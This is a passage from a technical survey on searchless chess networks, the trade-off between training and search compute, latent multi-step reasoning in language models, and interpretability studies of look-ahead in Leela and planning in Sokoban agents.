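The paper offers possible explanations for the difference of almost 600 points between the model's Elo ratings against people and against programs. An Elo rating depends on the group of players in which a player earns it. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so few games connect the two groups and their ratings may not be comparable. The model also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs probably exploit more often than people do.

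The last explanation is that people tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the model can have trouble finishing a won game. Its training data gave a forced win in three moves and a forced win in five the same value, 100 per cent. The model may therefore start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose. To reduce the problem, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the model's top five moves when the model predicted a chance of winning above 99 per cent for all five and Stockfish agreed. The playing agent therefore used some search in won positions.

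Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call such networks master-level players. They point out that online ratings are well above in-person ratings for players of the same strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours to think. Ruoss and colleagues' result against people comes from 174 games.

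### How much compute a searchless decision takes

An agent that doesn't search doesn't necessarily use much less compute than one that does. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) estimates that the 270M model uses 427 billion FLOP per decision, assuming 20 legal moves. With 30 legal moves, the figure would be about 640 billion. The paper estimates that one pass of AlphaZero's much smaller network uses 1.77 billion FLOP, so 400 simulations use about 708 billion. AlphaZero's tree search therefore uses about as much compute as the 270M model uses to evaluate each legal move once, and AlphaZero with search is rated 171 points higher.

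Other searchless networks use far less compute. Monroe and Chalmers designed the Chessformer, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns how every pair of squares is related. For a bishop, a distant square on the same diagonal may matter more than the square beside it.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design by letting these relations change with the position. The resulting network, Leela-CF, has 191 million weights. The table compares both generations with the 270M model, which both studies rate at 2299 to set the scale.

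| Agent | Forward passes per decision | FLOP per decision | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-6M, policy | 1 | 0.214 billion | 2105 |
| Leela-CF, policy | 1 | 7.6 billion | 2374 |
| CF-240M, policy | 1 | 12.8 billion | 2347 |
| Leela-CF, value | about 20 | 152 billion | 2466 |
| CF-240M, value | about 20 | 256 billion | 2385 |
| ChessBench 270M | about 20 | 427 billion | 2299 |

Leela-CF's policy network is rated 75 points higher than the 270M model and uses 1/56 as much compute per decision. The lead is only slightly larger than the two ratings' margins of error added together, but the difference in compute is not in doubt. Evaluating every legal move instead raises Leela-CF's rating by 92 points, to 2466, but takes 20 times as much compute. That rating is almost the same as AlphaZero's 2470 with 400 simulations, although the two results come from different tournaments.

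Monroe and Chalmers took their AlphaZero ratings from the ChessBench paper. They list 1620 for the policy network and 1853 for the value network, but the paper's current version lists 1777 and 1992. Their conclusion that the six-million-weight Chessformer beats AlphaZero's policy network holds with either set of ratings, but the current ratings reduce its lead from 485 points to 328.

The Chessformers' ability to choose moves with little compute also depends on a large amount of earlier search. Monroe and Chalmers trained CF-240M on 500 million games that an older Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move. At roughly 200 positions per game, generating the games took about 60 trillion position evaluations. Training used only about 15 billion of the 100 billion recorded positions.

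In some positions, a single pass through a network does better than an enormous search. In one game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent can't break through. When Monroe and Chalmers gave the position to CF-240M, it assigned 92.8 per cent probability to the only move that draws and correctly predicted a draw as the most likely result. Stockfish still evaluated its own position as clearly winning after examining 11 billion positions. The example is hand-picked, but it shows that a network can learn patterns whose consequences lie too far ahead for a search to reach.

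Time per move is a poor measure of how much arithmetic a system does. On a single AI chip, the 270M model took 57 milliseconds per move and Leela's policy network took about 4. Leela's value network took 117 milliseconds, as long as Leela's full search with 400 simulations, because Ruoss and colleagues ran it on the legal moves one after another. Evaluating the moves together would probably have been much faster without reducing the amount of arithmetic.

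### Should a searchless player imitate a search?

Leela's networks learn to reproduce the visit counts of a tree search. Miłosz and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for a network that will play without search. The visit counts are only a rough guide to the move that gives a searchless player its best chance of winning. A sacrifice might be excellent for a program that can calculate the next ten moves exactly but poor for one that is likely to go wrong on the third. The training games also come from players that search, and a searchless player makes different mistakes and reaches different positions.

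Both problems should disappear if the network learns from the results of its own searchless games. Miłosz and colleagues started from a released Leela Chessformer with a rating of 2374 and trained it further by self-play without any tree search. For each move a, they compared the position before it, s, with the position after it, s′:

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v is the expected score for the player to move, between 0 and 1. If v is 0.55 before the move and the opponent's expected score after it is 0.40, the player's expected score is now 0.60, so A is 0.05 and the move turned out slightly better than expected. Training makes moves with positive A more likely and moves with negative A less likely.

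Training of this kind can easily narrow a policy too far. Once a move's probability falls close to zero, the network almost never plays it again and so can't find out that it was good. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the policy loss:

l = −A log π(a | s) + β Σ π₀(b | s) log(π₀(b | s) / π(b | s))

The original network's probabilities are π₀, the new network's are π, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. The penalty becomes large if the new network assigns almost no probability to a move that the original rated highly. The usual alternative, an entropy bonus, rewards spreading probability over all legal moves, including terrible ones. The researchers call their penalty prior-directed exploration.

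After 2,000 training steps, the best-rated version with this penalty was 16.6 points stronger than the original, with a margin of error of 8.3. In direct play it won 361 games, drew 318 and lost 321. This small gain is probably an overestimate, because the version was the best of many variants. The network also gained 9.8 points without any penalty, using a sampling rule that made self-play more decisive in settled positions, so the penalty wasn't the only source of improvement.

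The argument against imitation is sound, but the experiment suggests that the mistaken target does this network little harm, though 2,000 steps may have been too few to show the full effect. The method is also limited, since the network mostly improved on near misses. Further training corrected none of the 390 puzzle positions where the original network had given the right move less than 5 per cent probability, but it corrected about 41 per cent of the errors where the network had given that move more than 30 per cent.

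The same study shows why puzzle scores can be misleading. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, by far the largest gain in the study, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. The network had presumably learned to look for brilliant tactical moves in positions that needed a quiet one. The 270M ChessBench model shows a milder gap between puzzle accuracy and playing strength, since it matches AlphaZero with search on puzzles but loses to it over whole games.

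### Language models that answer at once

Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by making it answer immediately, without written reasoning, so that it can't use earlier tokens to work out intermediate steps. Most such tests measure whether the model can combine several facts or operations internally.

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported how well models answer questions that require combining several facts. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of such two-step questions correctly and 34 per cent of three-step questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 per cent, and the later Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

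Accuracy falls faster as steps are added than it would if every step were equally reliable. If Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at each step independently with probability 0.77, it would answer about 60 per cent of two-step questions and 46 per cent of three-step questions, but it answered only 34 per cent of the three-step questions. Later steps may be harder to do within one pass, though the longer questions may also involve more obscure facts.

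Models may sometimes answer questions like these because their training data already connected the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this more strictly by training GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and other models on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Greenblatt's questions use only real facts, so his results with newer models don't overturn this finding.

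In arithmetic, performance depends strongly on the kind of problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models on 1,000 problems per task with reasoning disabled, and started each reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with the result. GPT-5.5 multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B reached 90.6 per cent after ten worked examples, but scored close to zero on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations.

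This is probably because a network can compute many parts of a product in parallel, whereas each nested operation depends on the result of the one inside it. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and training must fit the whole chain of nested operations into them.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured the length of such chains directly in *The Depth Ceiling*, using star-shaped graphs in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model receives a list of the graph's connections, along with the centre and the end point of one branch, and must name the first node on that branch. All the first nodes look alike, so the model has to trace the branch. With four branches, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

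Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it only the correct first node, with no intermediate steps. A small transformer trained from scratch managed branches of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, already pretrained on vast amounts of text, managed five. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4, but it managed seven with examples in its prompt and its reasoning switched off. The criterion was generous, because a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

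These limits depend on what a model learns in training as well as on what a forward pass can compute. Models trained on branches of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but models trained on five-step branches could later solve some of those longer problems. Saparov and colleagues had earlier trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long problems, and these models handled at least 15 steps in a single pass. Presumably the models learned a partial method from the short problems and extended it as training continued.

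Xu and colleagues trained models to write out their reasoning, tracing the path backwards from the end point. The models solved 20-step branches after only 20 training updates.

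## How much search does extra training replace?

In the board game Hex, a player trained with ten times as much compute needs only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this ratio by comparing players that reached the same strength with different mixtures of training and search. Later work found that the ratio changes with playing strength even in Hex and varies widely between tasks.

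### The Hex experiments

Jones chose Hex partly because its difficulty changes with the size of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the training runs differed in length. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, which gave him players at every stage.

An older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero and measured the other players against it. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best achievable rating by about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of their games.

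All of these players used a search tree of 64 nodes, both in training and in the matches. A node is one position in the tree, and evaluating it takes one forward pass. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied their trees from 1 node to 512. For each rating, he looked for the smallest combinations of training and per-decision compute that reached it. These combinations lay roughly on straight lines on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the per-decision compute needed for the same rating by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of one node.

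If the networks are the same size, a player with 100 times as much training could therefore replace a 225-node search with one forward pass. Replacing a 512-node search would take about 200 times as much.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement in play, and he was surprised that one could substitute for the other so easily. He suggests that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play over the whole distribution of positions.

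One of Jones's networks that can play 9×9 Hex perfectly uses about 500,000 FLOP per pass, so a 64-node search with it takes 32 million. A fifteenfold reduction in search would save about 30 million FLOP per decision. If this required raising training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, the total savings would match the extra training compute after about 3 billion decisions. Jones's explanation accounts for the large number of decisions, but it doesn't explain why ten times more training would reduce search by a factor of fifteen rather than five or fifty.

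### The cheapest split between training and search

Jones didn't calculate what his rate implies for an agent that makes many decisions, but the calculation is short. Suppose that an agent must reach a fixed strength and will make N decisions. Let T be its training compute and S the compute it needs for each decision. At Jones's rate,

S = K · T^(−a), with a = log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18

where K is a constant that depends on the strength required. The total cost is

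T + N · S = T + N · K · T^(−a)

The derivative of this cost with respect to T is 1 − a · N · K · T^(−a−1). Setting it to zero gives the cheapest plan:

T = a · N · S

Training's share of the total is then a / (1 + a), or about 54 per cent. This share doesn't depend on N, although the amounts of training and search do. An agent that will make 100 times as many decisions should get about 8 times as much training, and then needs a twelfth as much search per decision. The break-even formula compared two finished systems, whereas here the developer can choose how much to train.

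*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, proves a general rule for dividing compute between training and inference (running the trained model). If β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the plan that uses the least compute puts a fraction α / (α + β) of it into training. With β = 1 and α = 1.18, this is the 54 per cent above. Under this plan, training and inference use very different amounts of compute only if α is much larger or smaller than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, training's share is only two thirds.

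The result changes when S reaches its minimum of one forward pass. More training can still make the agent stronger, but it no longer reduces the compute used per decision. In the following example, an agent trained with 10¹³ FLOP needs 10⁹ FLOP of search per decision, and one forward pass takes 10⁶ FLOP.

| Decisions | Cheapest training compute (FLOP) | Compute per decision (FLOP) | Training's share of the total |
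|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 10¹³ | 10⁹ | 54% |
| 1.3 million | 10¹⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 54% |
| 190 million | 10¹⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁶ | 54% |
| 3 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁶ (one pass) | 54% |
| 300 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁶ (one pass) | 1.2% |

Beyond 3 billion decisions, the cheapest plan adds no more training, so training's share of the total falls.

Published energy figures are roughly in line with an even split. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) reports that inference accounted for 60 per cent of Google's machine learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, and for 65 per cent of the energy Meta used for a language model in 2022. This only weakly supports the theory, because energy is a rough stand-in for FLOP and the companies may have reached these shares for other reasons. Epoch AI also notes that developers can't know in advance how much people will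 use a model.

### Stronger players and other games

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) repeated and extended Jones's Hex measurements. Among weak players, ten times as much training replaced about 40 times as much search. Among strong players, 40 times as much training replaced about 13 times as much search, or only about 5 times as much search for each tenfold increase in training. Near perfect play, extra training no longer replaced search, because larger networks couldn't reach the highest ratings without a larger search as well.

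Jones's figure of fifteen therefore lies between a high rate for weak play and a low one for strong play. In the plan that uses the least total compute, training's share would be about 62 per cent at the rate for weak play and 41 per cent at the rate for strong play. The 54 per cent figure is fairly robust as a rough guide, but it isn't fixed for Hex.

For other board games, researchers have measured how much training improves play more thoroughly than how much search it replaces. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate part of the board after each move. Ten times as much training compute added about 220 Elo points in both games, less than half the gain in Hex. Neumann and Gros suggest that the type of game or the design of the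 networks might explain the difference.

The exponent a is the Elo gain from ten times as much training divided by the Elo gain from ten times as much search. A smaller benefit from training therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lower exchange rate, because search may also help less in these games. Neumann and Gros tested fully trained Connect Four agents with equal compute per move, so larger networks got smaller searches. Strength rose with network size, but the trend stopped at the largest networks. It continued to larger networks when every agent had more compute, which suggests that a large network still needs a certain amount of search to play its best.

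More training compute can even make a player worse if it goes into a larger network. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that ratings in Checkers and the board game Oware rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Their explanation starts from the frequency of positions, which in Connect Four and Pentago is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is a position's rank from most to least common. The Connect Four networks evaluated common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common positions come early in the game and take a conventional solver much longer.

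In Checkers and Oware, many games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are also very common. The larger networks became better at these positions and worse at early ones, which matter more for the result. This fits Jones's explanation of why training takes so much compute, because much of that compute may go to positions where improvement makes little difference.

### Epoch's survey of the trade

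Villalobos and Atkinson also compared several other ways of trading training compute for inference compute. They counted only the range in which saving one order of magnitude of either kind of compute requires less than six additional orders of magnitude of the other.

| Technique | Largest range in training compute | Largest range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
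| Monte Carlo tree search in Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Pruning: removing unimportant weights and retraining | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Many attempts, with cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Many attempts, with expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold |

As a rule of thumb, each technique cuts one kind of compute about tenfold and increases the other somewhat more than tenfold. Some techniques can be combined. In Hex, changing both the network's size relative to its training and its search gave a range almost equal to the sum of the two separate ranges, measured in orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson expect most combinations to do less well, because the techniques often save compute in the same way.

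The million-fold range is much less certain than the others. It comes from programming problems, where automatic tests can check every attempt, and the estimate extrapolates over twice the range of the data. On easier mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on Jones and this survey, and concludes that multiplying inference compute by 10 often helps as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 3 to 10. Jones's result for Hex is within this range, as multiplying search by 10 helps about as much as multiplying training by 7.

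### Smaller language models with more attempts

For language models, the number of weights affects both sides of the trade. Training a model with P weights on D tokens takes about 6PD FLOP, and running it takes about 2P FLOP per token. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from many training runs. The exponents α and β are unrelated to the exchange rates above. For a fixed amount of training compute, the formula implies a best balance between weights and data, usually about 20 tokens per weight. Developers often train a smaller model on far more data than this, which is called overtraining. The smaller model needs more training compute to reach the same loss but less compute to run.

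Overtraining also has a limit. Even with unlimited data, the loss can't fall below E + A / P^α, so a model that is too small can never match a larger model's loss. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that 16 times as much training compute can reduce the compute needed for a pass about fivefold before the returns become poor.

A small model can also make more attempts than a large one for the same cost. In 2024, Snell and colleagues showed that a smaller model with more compute at the moment of answering could outperform a larger one, but they worked with models that already existed. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked which model a developer should train when it will make k attempts at each problem. One of their two methods adds a term to the formula:

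L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

The loss here depends on the chance that at least one of the k attempts is correct. G and γ are also constants. With an inference budget of C FLOP, the model can make k = C / (2P) attempts. Reducing P makes the second term larger, but it allows more training data and more attempts, which make the last two terms smaller.

Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million weights, including 21 heavily overtrained models they trained themselves. They then compared real models with the same training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the same inference budget, 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token position, summed over all attempts. That inference budget allowed about 27 attempts from a 37-million-weight model but only one from a 901-million-weight model.

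The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the 37-million-weight model succeeded on 49.9 per cent of problems, compared with 27.3 per cent for the best conventionally trained model, which had 455 million weights. The training budget allowed about 3,100 tokens per weight for the smaller model and about 21 for the larger one. On a set of simple reasoning problems, the overtrained model scored 57.9 per cent and the conventionally trained one 18.4 per cent. Further training on example questions reduced the advantage in some cases but didn't remove it. On the science questions of SciQ, the overtrained model still led by 66.8 to 57.6 per cent after the better-performing version of this training.

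These results are good evidence that the planned number of attempts should affect how developers train small models. They are weaker evidence about large models, because every model had fewer than a billion weights and several scores were close to zero. On one set of school science questions, the best overtrained model scored 0.14 per cent and the best conventional model scored 0.07 per cent. The study fixes the training and inference budgets separately, so it doesn't measure how much search a given increase in training would replace.

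*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares much larger models that write out their reasoning. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, leading models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens, while those trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million. The paper puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but these token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

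Fourteen is close to Jones's fifteen, but probably by coincidence. Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens rather than FLOP, and models with less training tend to be smaller. If both groups had the best number of weights for their training compute, each token from the smaller models would take about a third as much compute, and the FLOP ratio would be between 4 and 5. The models also came from different developers and periods, so training compute wasn't the only difference.

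Extra reasoning also made up for less training much better on some tasks than on others. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released both models on the same day, but the larger one had about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, the smaller one gained more. In every release period, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens.

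### Training a model to reason more briefly

Extra training can also shorten a model's written reasoning. *Think Right* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called TRAAC. The model attempts each training problem eight times, and TRAAC estimates the problem's difficulty from the share of correct attempts. It then deletes the reasoning steps that receive the least attention from the model at the end of its reasoning, removing more on easy problems. The model answers again from the shortened reasoning. Training rewards correct answers and gives short correct answers an additional reward.

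Singh and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of more general reasoning. LC-R1, another method for shortening reasoning, cut the length much more but also lowered accuracy. The FLOP figures in the table are twice the number of weights times the number of tokens, and leave out smaller computations, such as processing the question.

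| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average tokens per question | FLOP per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,600 | 6.1 × 10¹³ | 39.8% |
| After TRAAC | 4,800 | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 48.2% |
| After LC-R1 | 1,900 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 27.2% |

TRAAC saves about 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per question, so its savings equal each 10¹⁸ FLOP of additional training after about 45,000 questions. The increase in accuracy may be partly due to the test's length limit. Singh and colleagues stopped every answer at 10,000 tokens, and the original model averaged 9,200 on the hardest mathematics problems. It probably reached the limit before finishing many of them, whereas a model with shorter reasoning could finish. On a second model with 7 billion weights, TRAAC reduced the average length by only 13 per cent and raised accuracy by 3.3 points.

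### Choosing among answers without a reliable check

Extra attempts can replace training only if someone or something can recognize a good one. Roberts and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, so their small models never had to pick one answer. A user who receives 27 different answers and can't tell which is right benefits much less.

Villalobos and Atkinson show the effect with data from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. AlphaCode's success rate kept rising with more attempts when any correct attempt counted, but the gains levelled off when it could submit only ten, because the filter that picked the ten didn't always keep the correct ones. This is why the range in their survey is much smaller when answers are hard to check than when they are easy to check.

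If the judge is poor, extra attempts can make the chosen answer worse. Suppose the correct answer to a numerical question is 10, a model's answers scatter around 8, and the judge gives higher scores to answers closer to 12. The judge's choice from a few attempts will usually be higher than 8 and so closer to 10, but thousands of attempts will include some answers close to 12, and the judge will pick one of those.

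*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of this kind. If the judge's standard is close enough to the truth, the error keeps falling as the number of attempts k grows. If the judge always picks the attempt closest to the truth, the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/k². If its standard is far enough from the truth, there is a best number of attempts, beyond which the error rises again. Experiments in which one language model judged another's answers to school mathematics problems also showed a best number. In the mathematical model, the advantage of making more attempts over collecting more training data shrinks as the task becomes harder.

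## Does a single forward pass contain search of its own?

A chess network that plays without a tree search may choose its moves by recognizing patterns, having learned which moves tend to be good in positions with certain features. Or its layers may run a compressed search, computing what would follow from a move before the network selects it.

In one puzzle, White wins by giving up a knight on the square g6. Black can only take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network might play the knight move through pattern recognition, because similar sacrifices near a king have usually worked, or through internal search, because its layers had worked out the checkmate on h4.

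Counting FLOP can't distinguish these cases, because a forward pass does the same multiplications and additions whatever values the weights have. A copy of the network with random weights uses exactly as many FLOP as the trained one, even though it plays nonsense. The difference could still matter for an effort measure. A pattern recognizer depends on similar situations having appeared in its training, while a network that searches internally may find a good action that no learned pattern suggests. Such a network would be doing direct optimization within the forward pass, though from outside it would look like amortized optimization.

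Researchers have looked for internal search by reading and changing a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes during a pass. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Leela and from small networks that play Sokoban.

### Look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela policy network with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. Like the Chessformers, the network is a transformer with separate activations for each square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares.

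The researchers wanted positions that a network probably couldn't solve with simple patterns. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, removed those a smaller Leela network could solve, and kept only those the full network solved. About 22,500 remained. Each has a single winning first move and a best line of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately.

Their main method was activation patching. They made a small change to a position, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then ran the original position again with the activations on one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. If the probability of the correct move fell sharply, the original activations there had held information the network needed. To target look-ahead, they chose changes that strongly affected the full network's choice but had little effect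 on the smaller network's.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. In the example, this square is h4, which is still empty when White chooses the first move. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

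The important information also moves during the pass, from the third move's landing square in the middle layers to the first move's in the late layers. One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry part of it. This head has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. When Jenner and colleagues set the entry linking those two squares to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect.

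Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook or a knight. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, which suggests that the network uses the matching heads to work out what the piece would do from its new square.

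Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe identified the third move's landing square in 92 per cent of puzzles. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right in 15 per cent, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later identified more attention heads involved in look-ahead.

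This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in hard tactical puzzles, because changing its representations of future moves changes the move it chooses now, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary positions. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were smaller in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines. It could follow one promising line for three moves without searching among alternatives.

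### When later layers override the right move

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the logit lens to the same Leela network. This method switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passes the result to the network's output stage, which shows the move the network would prefer if its computation ended at that layer.

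In many puzzles, which the researchers call forgotten, an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final layer preferred another. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it forgot. The filters remove easy puzzles, so these counts don't give a general failure rate. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6 per cent, and other figures in the study imply that it forgot about 450.

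Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Patching produced the same pattern across layers as before, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two moves, the final output still gave the correct move a probability of 5.8 per cent. Removing the single attention entry described above reduced that to 1.0 per cent.

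Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe play. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97.0 per cent of cases, its value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move its policy preferred.

To test this explanation, they shifted the activations in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose the strength of the shift on the broader set and then applied it to the forgotten puzzles, recovering 71.7 per cent of them. Shifts in random directions helped much less on the broader set. The experiment supports the idea that caution causes many of the errors. However, with the shift, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved, so some of the gain may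 come from more aggressive play, which tends to work in puzzles.

The training objective doesn't seem to be the problem. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. These positions probably never came up in training, where cautious moves were usually right.

They also measured how much tree search the full engine needs to recover the forgotten moves when it uses either the final policy or the policy read from the layer before it.

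| Search limit (positions) | Forgotten puzzles solved with the final policy | Solved with the policy from the layer before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Removing the last layer would still make the network weaker. Without search, the network would recover about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 of the solved ones, and in whole games the last layer adds about 600 Elo points. But tests based only on the final moves would miss thousands of correct answers that the network had already computed, so they can underestimate what happens inside a pass.

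### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network that plays the game well. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs them three times before each move, for nine layers of computation in sequence. It also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished computation. It learns from rewards for its moves, without being given a model of the rules or a planning algorithm.

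In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million weights to play the puzzle game. They gave it extra thinking steps by showing it the same position repeatedly without carrying out its moves. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, and levels with long solutions benefited most. Performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

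The network also gained time without this help. It sometimes walked in circles before pushing a box, and the plan researchers could read from its activations changed 60 per cent faster during these circles. An effort limit on each step wouldn't prevent this, because every step uses the same amount of compute and the network gets more for an important push by taking more steps before it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* whether a similar DRC network plans. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict from each square's activations whether the agent would push a box off that square and, if so, the direction of the next push. Each probe had only 160 weights but did far better than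 probes given the raw board.

The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In several examples, the network extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one example, it replaced a short route that turned out to be impossible with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent by changing the plan in its activations. Such plans emerged during training together with the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking steps.

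In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network's plans influence its actions on difficult levels. They changed the activations so that a probe would read a different direction for a box, and the agent followed the new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure was 82.5 per cent. The failures may occur because the network avoids moves that would trap a box. The same test on the agent's own predicted path worked in only 20.7 per cent of cases, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes.

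In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in the same network. Its three layers have 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers describe future routes. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

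1. Weights that respond to the image of the board start short routes at the boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each route square by square, preferring to continue straight ahead.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. Where two routes compete for a box, the direction with the higher number suppresses the other.

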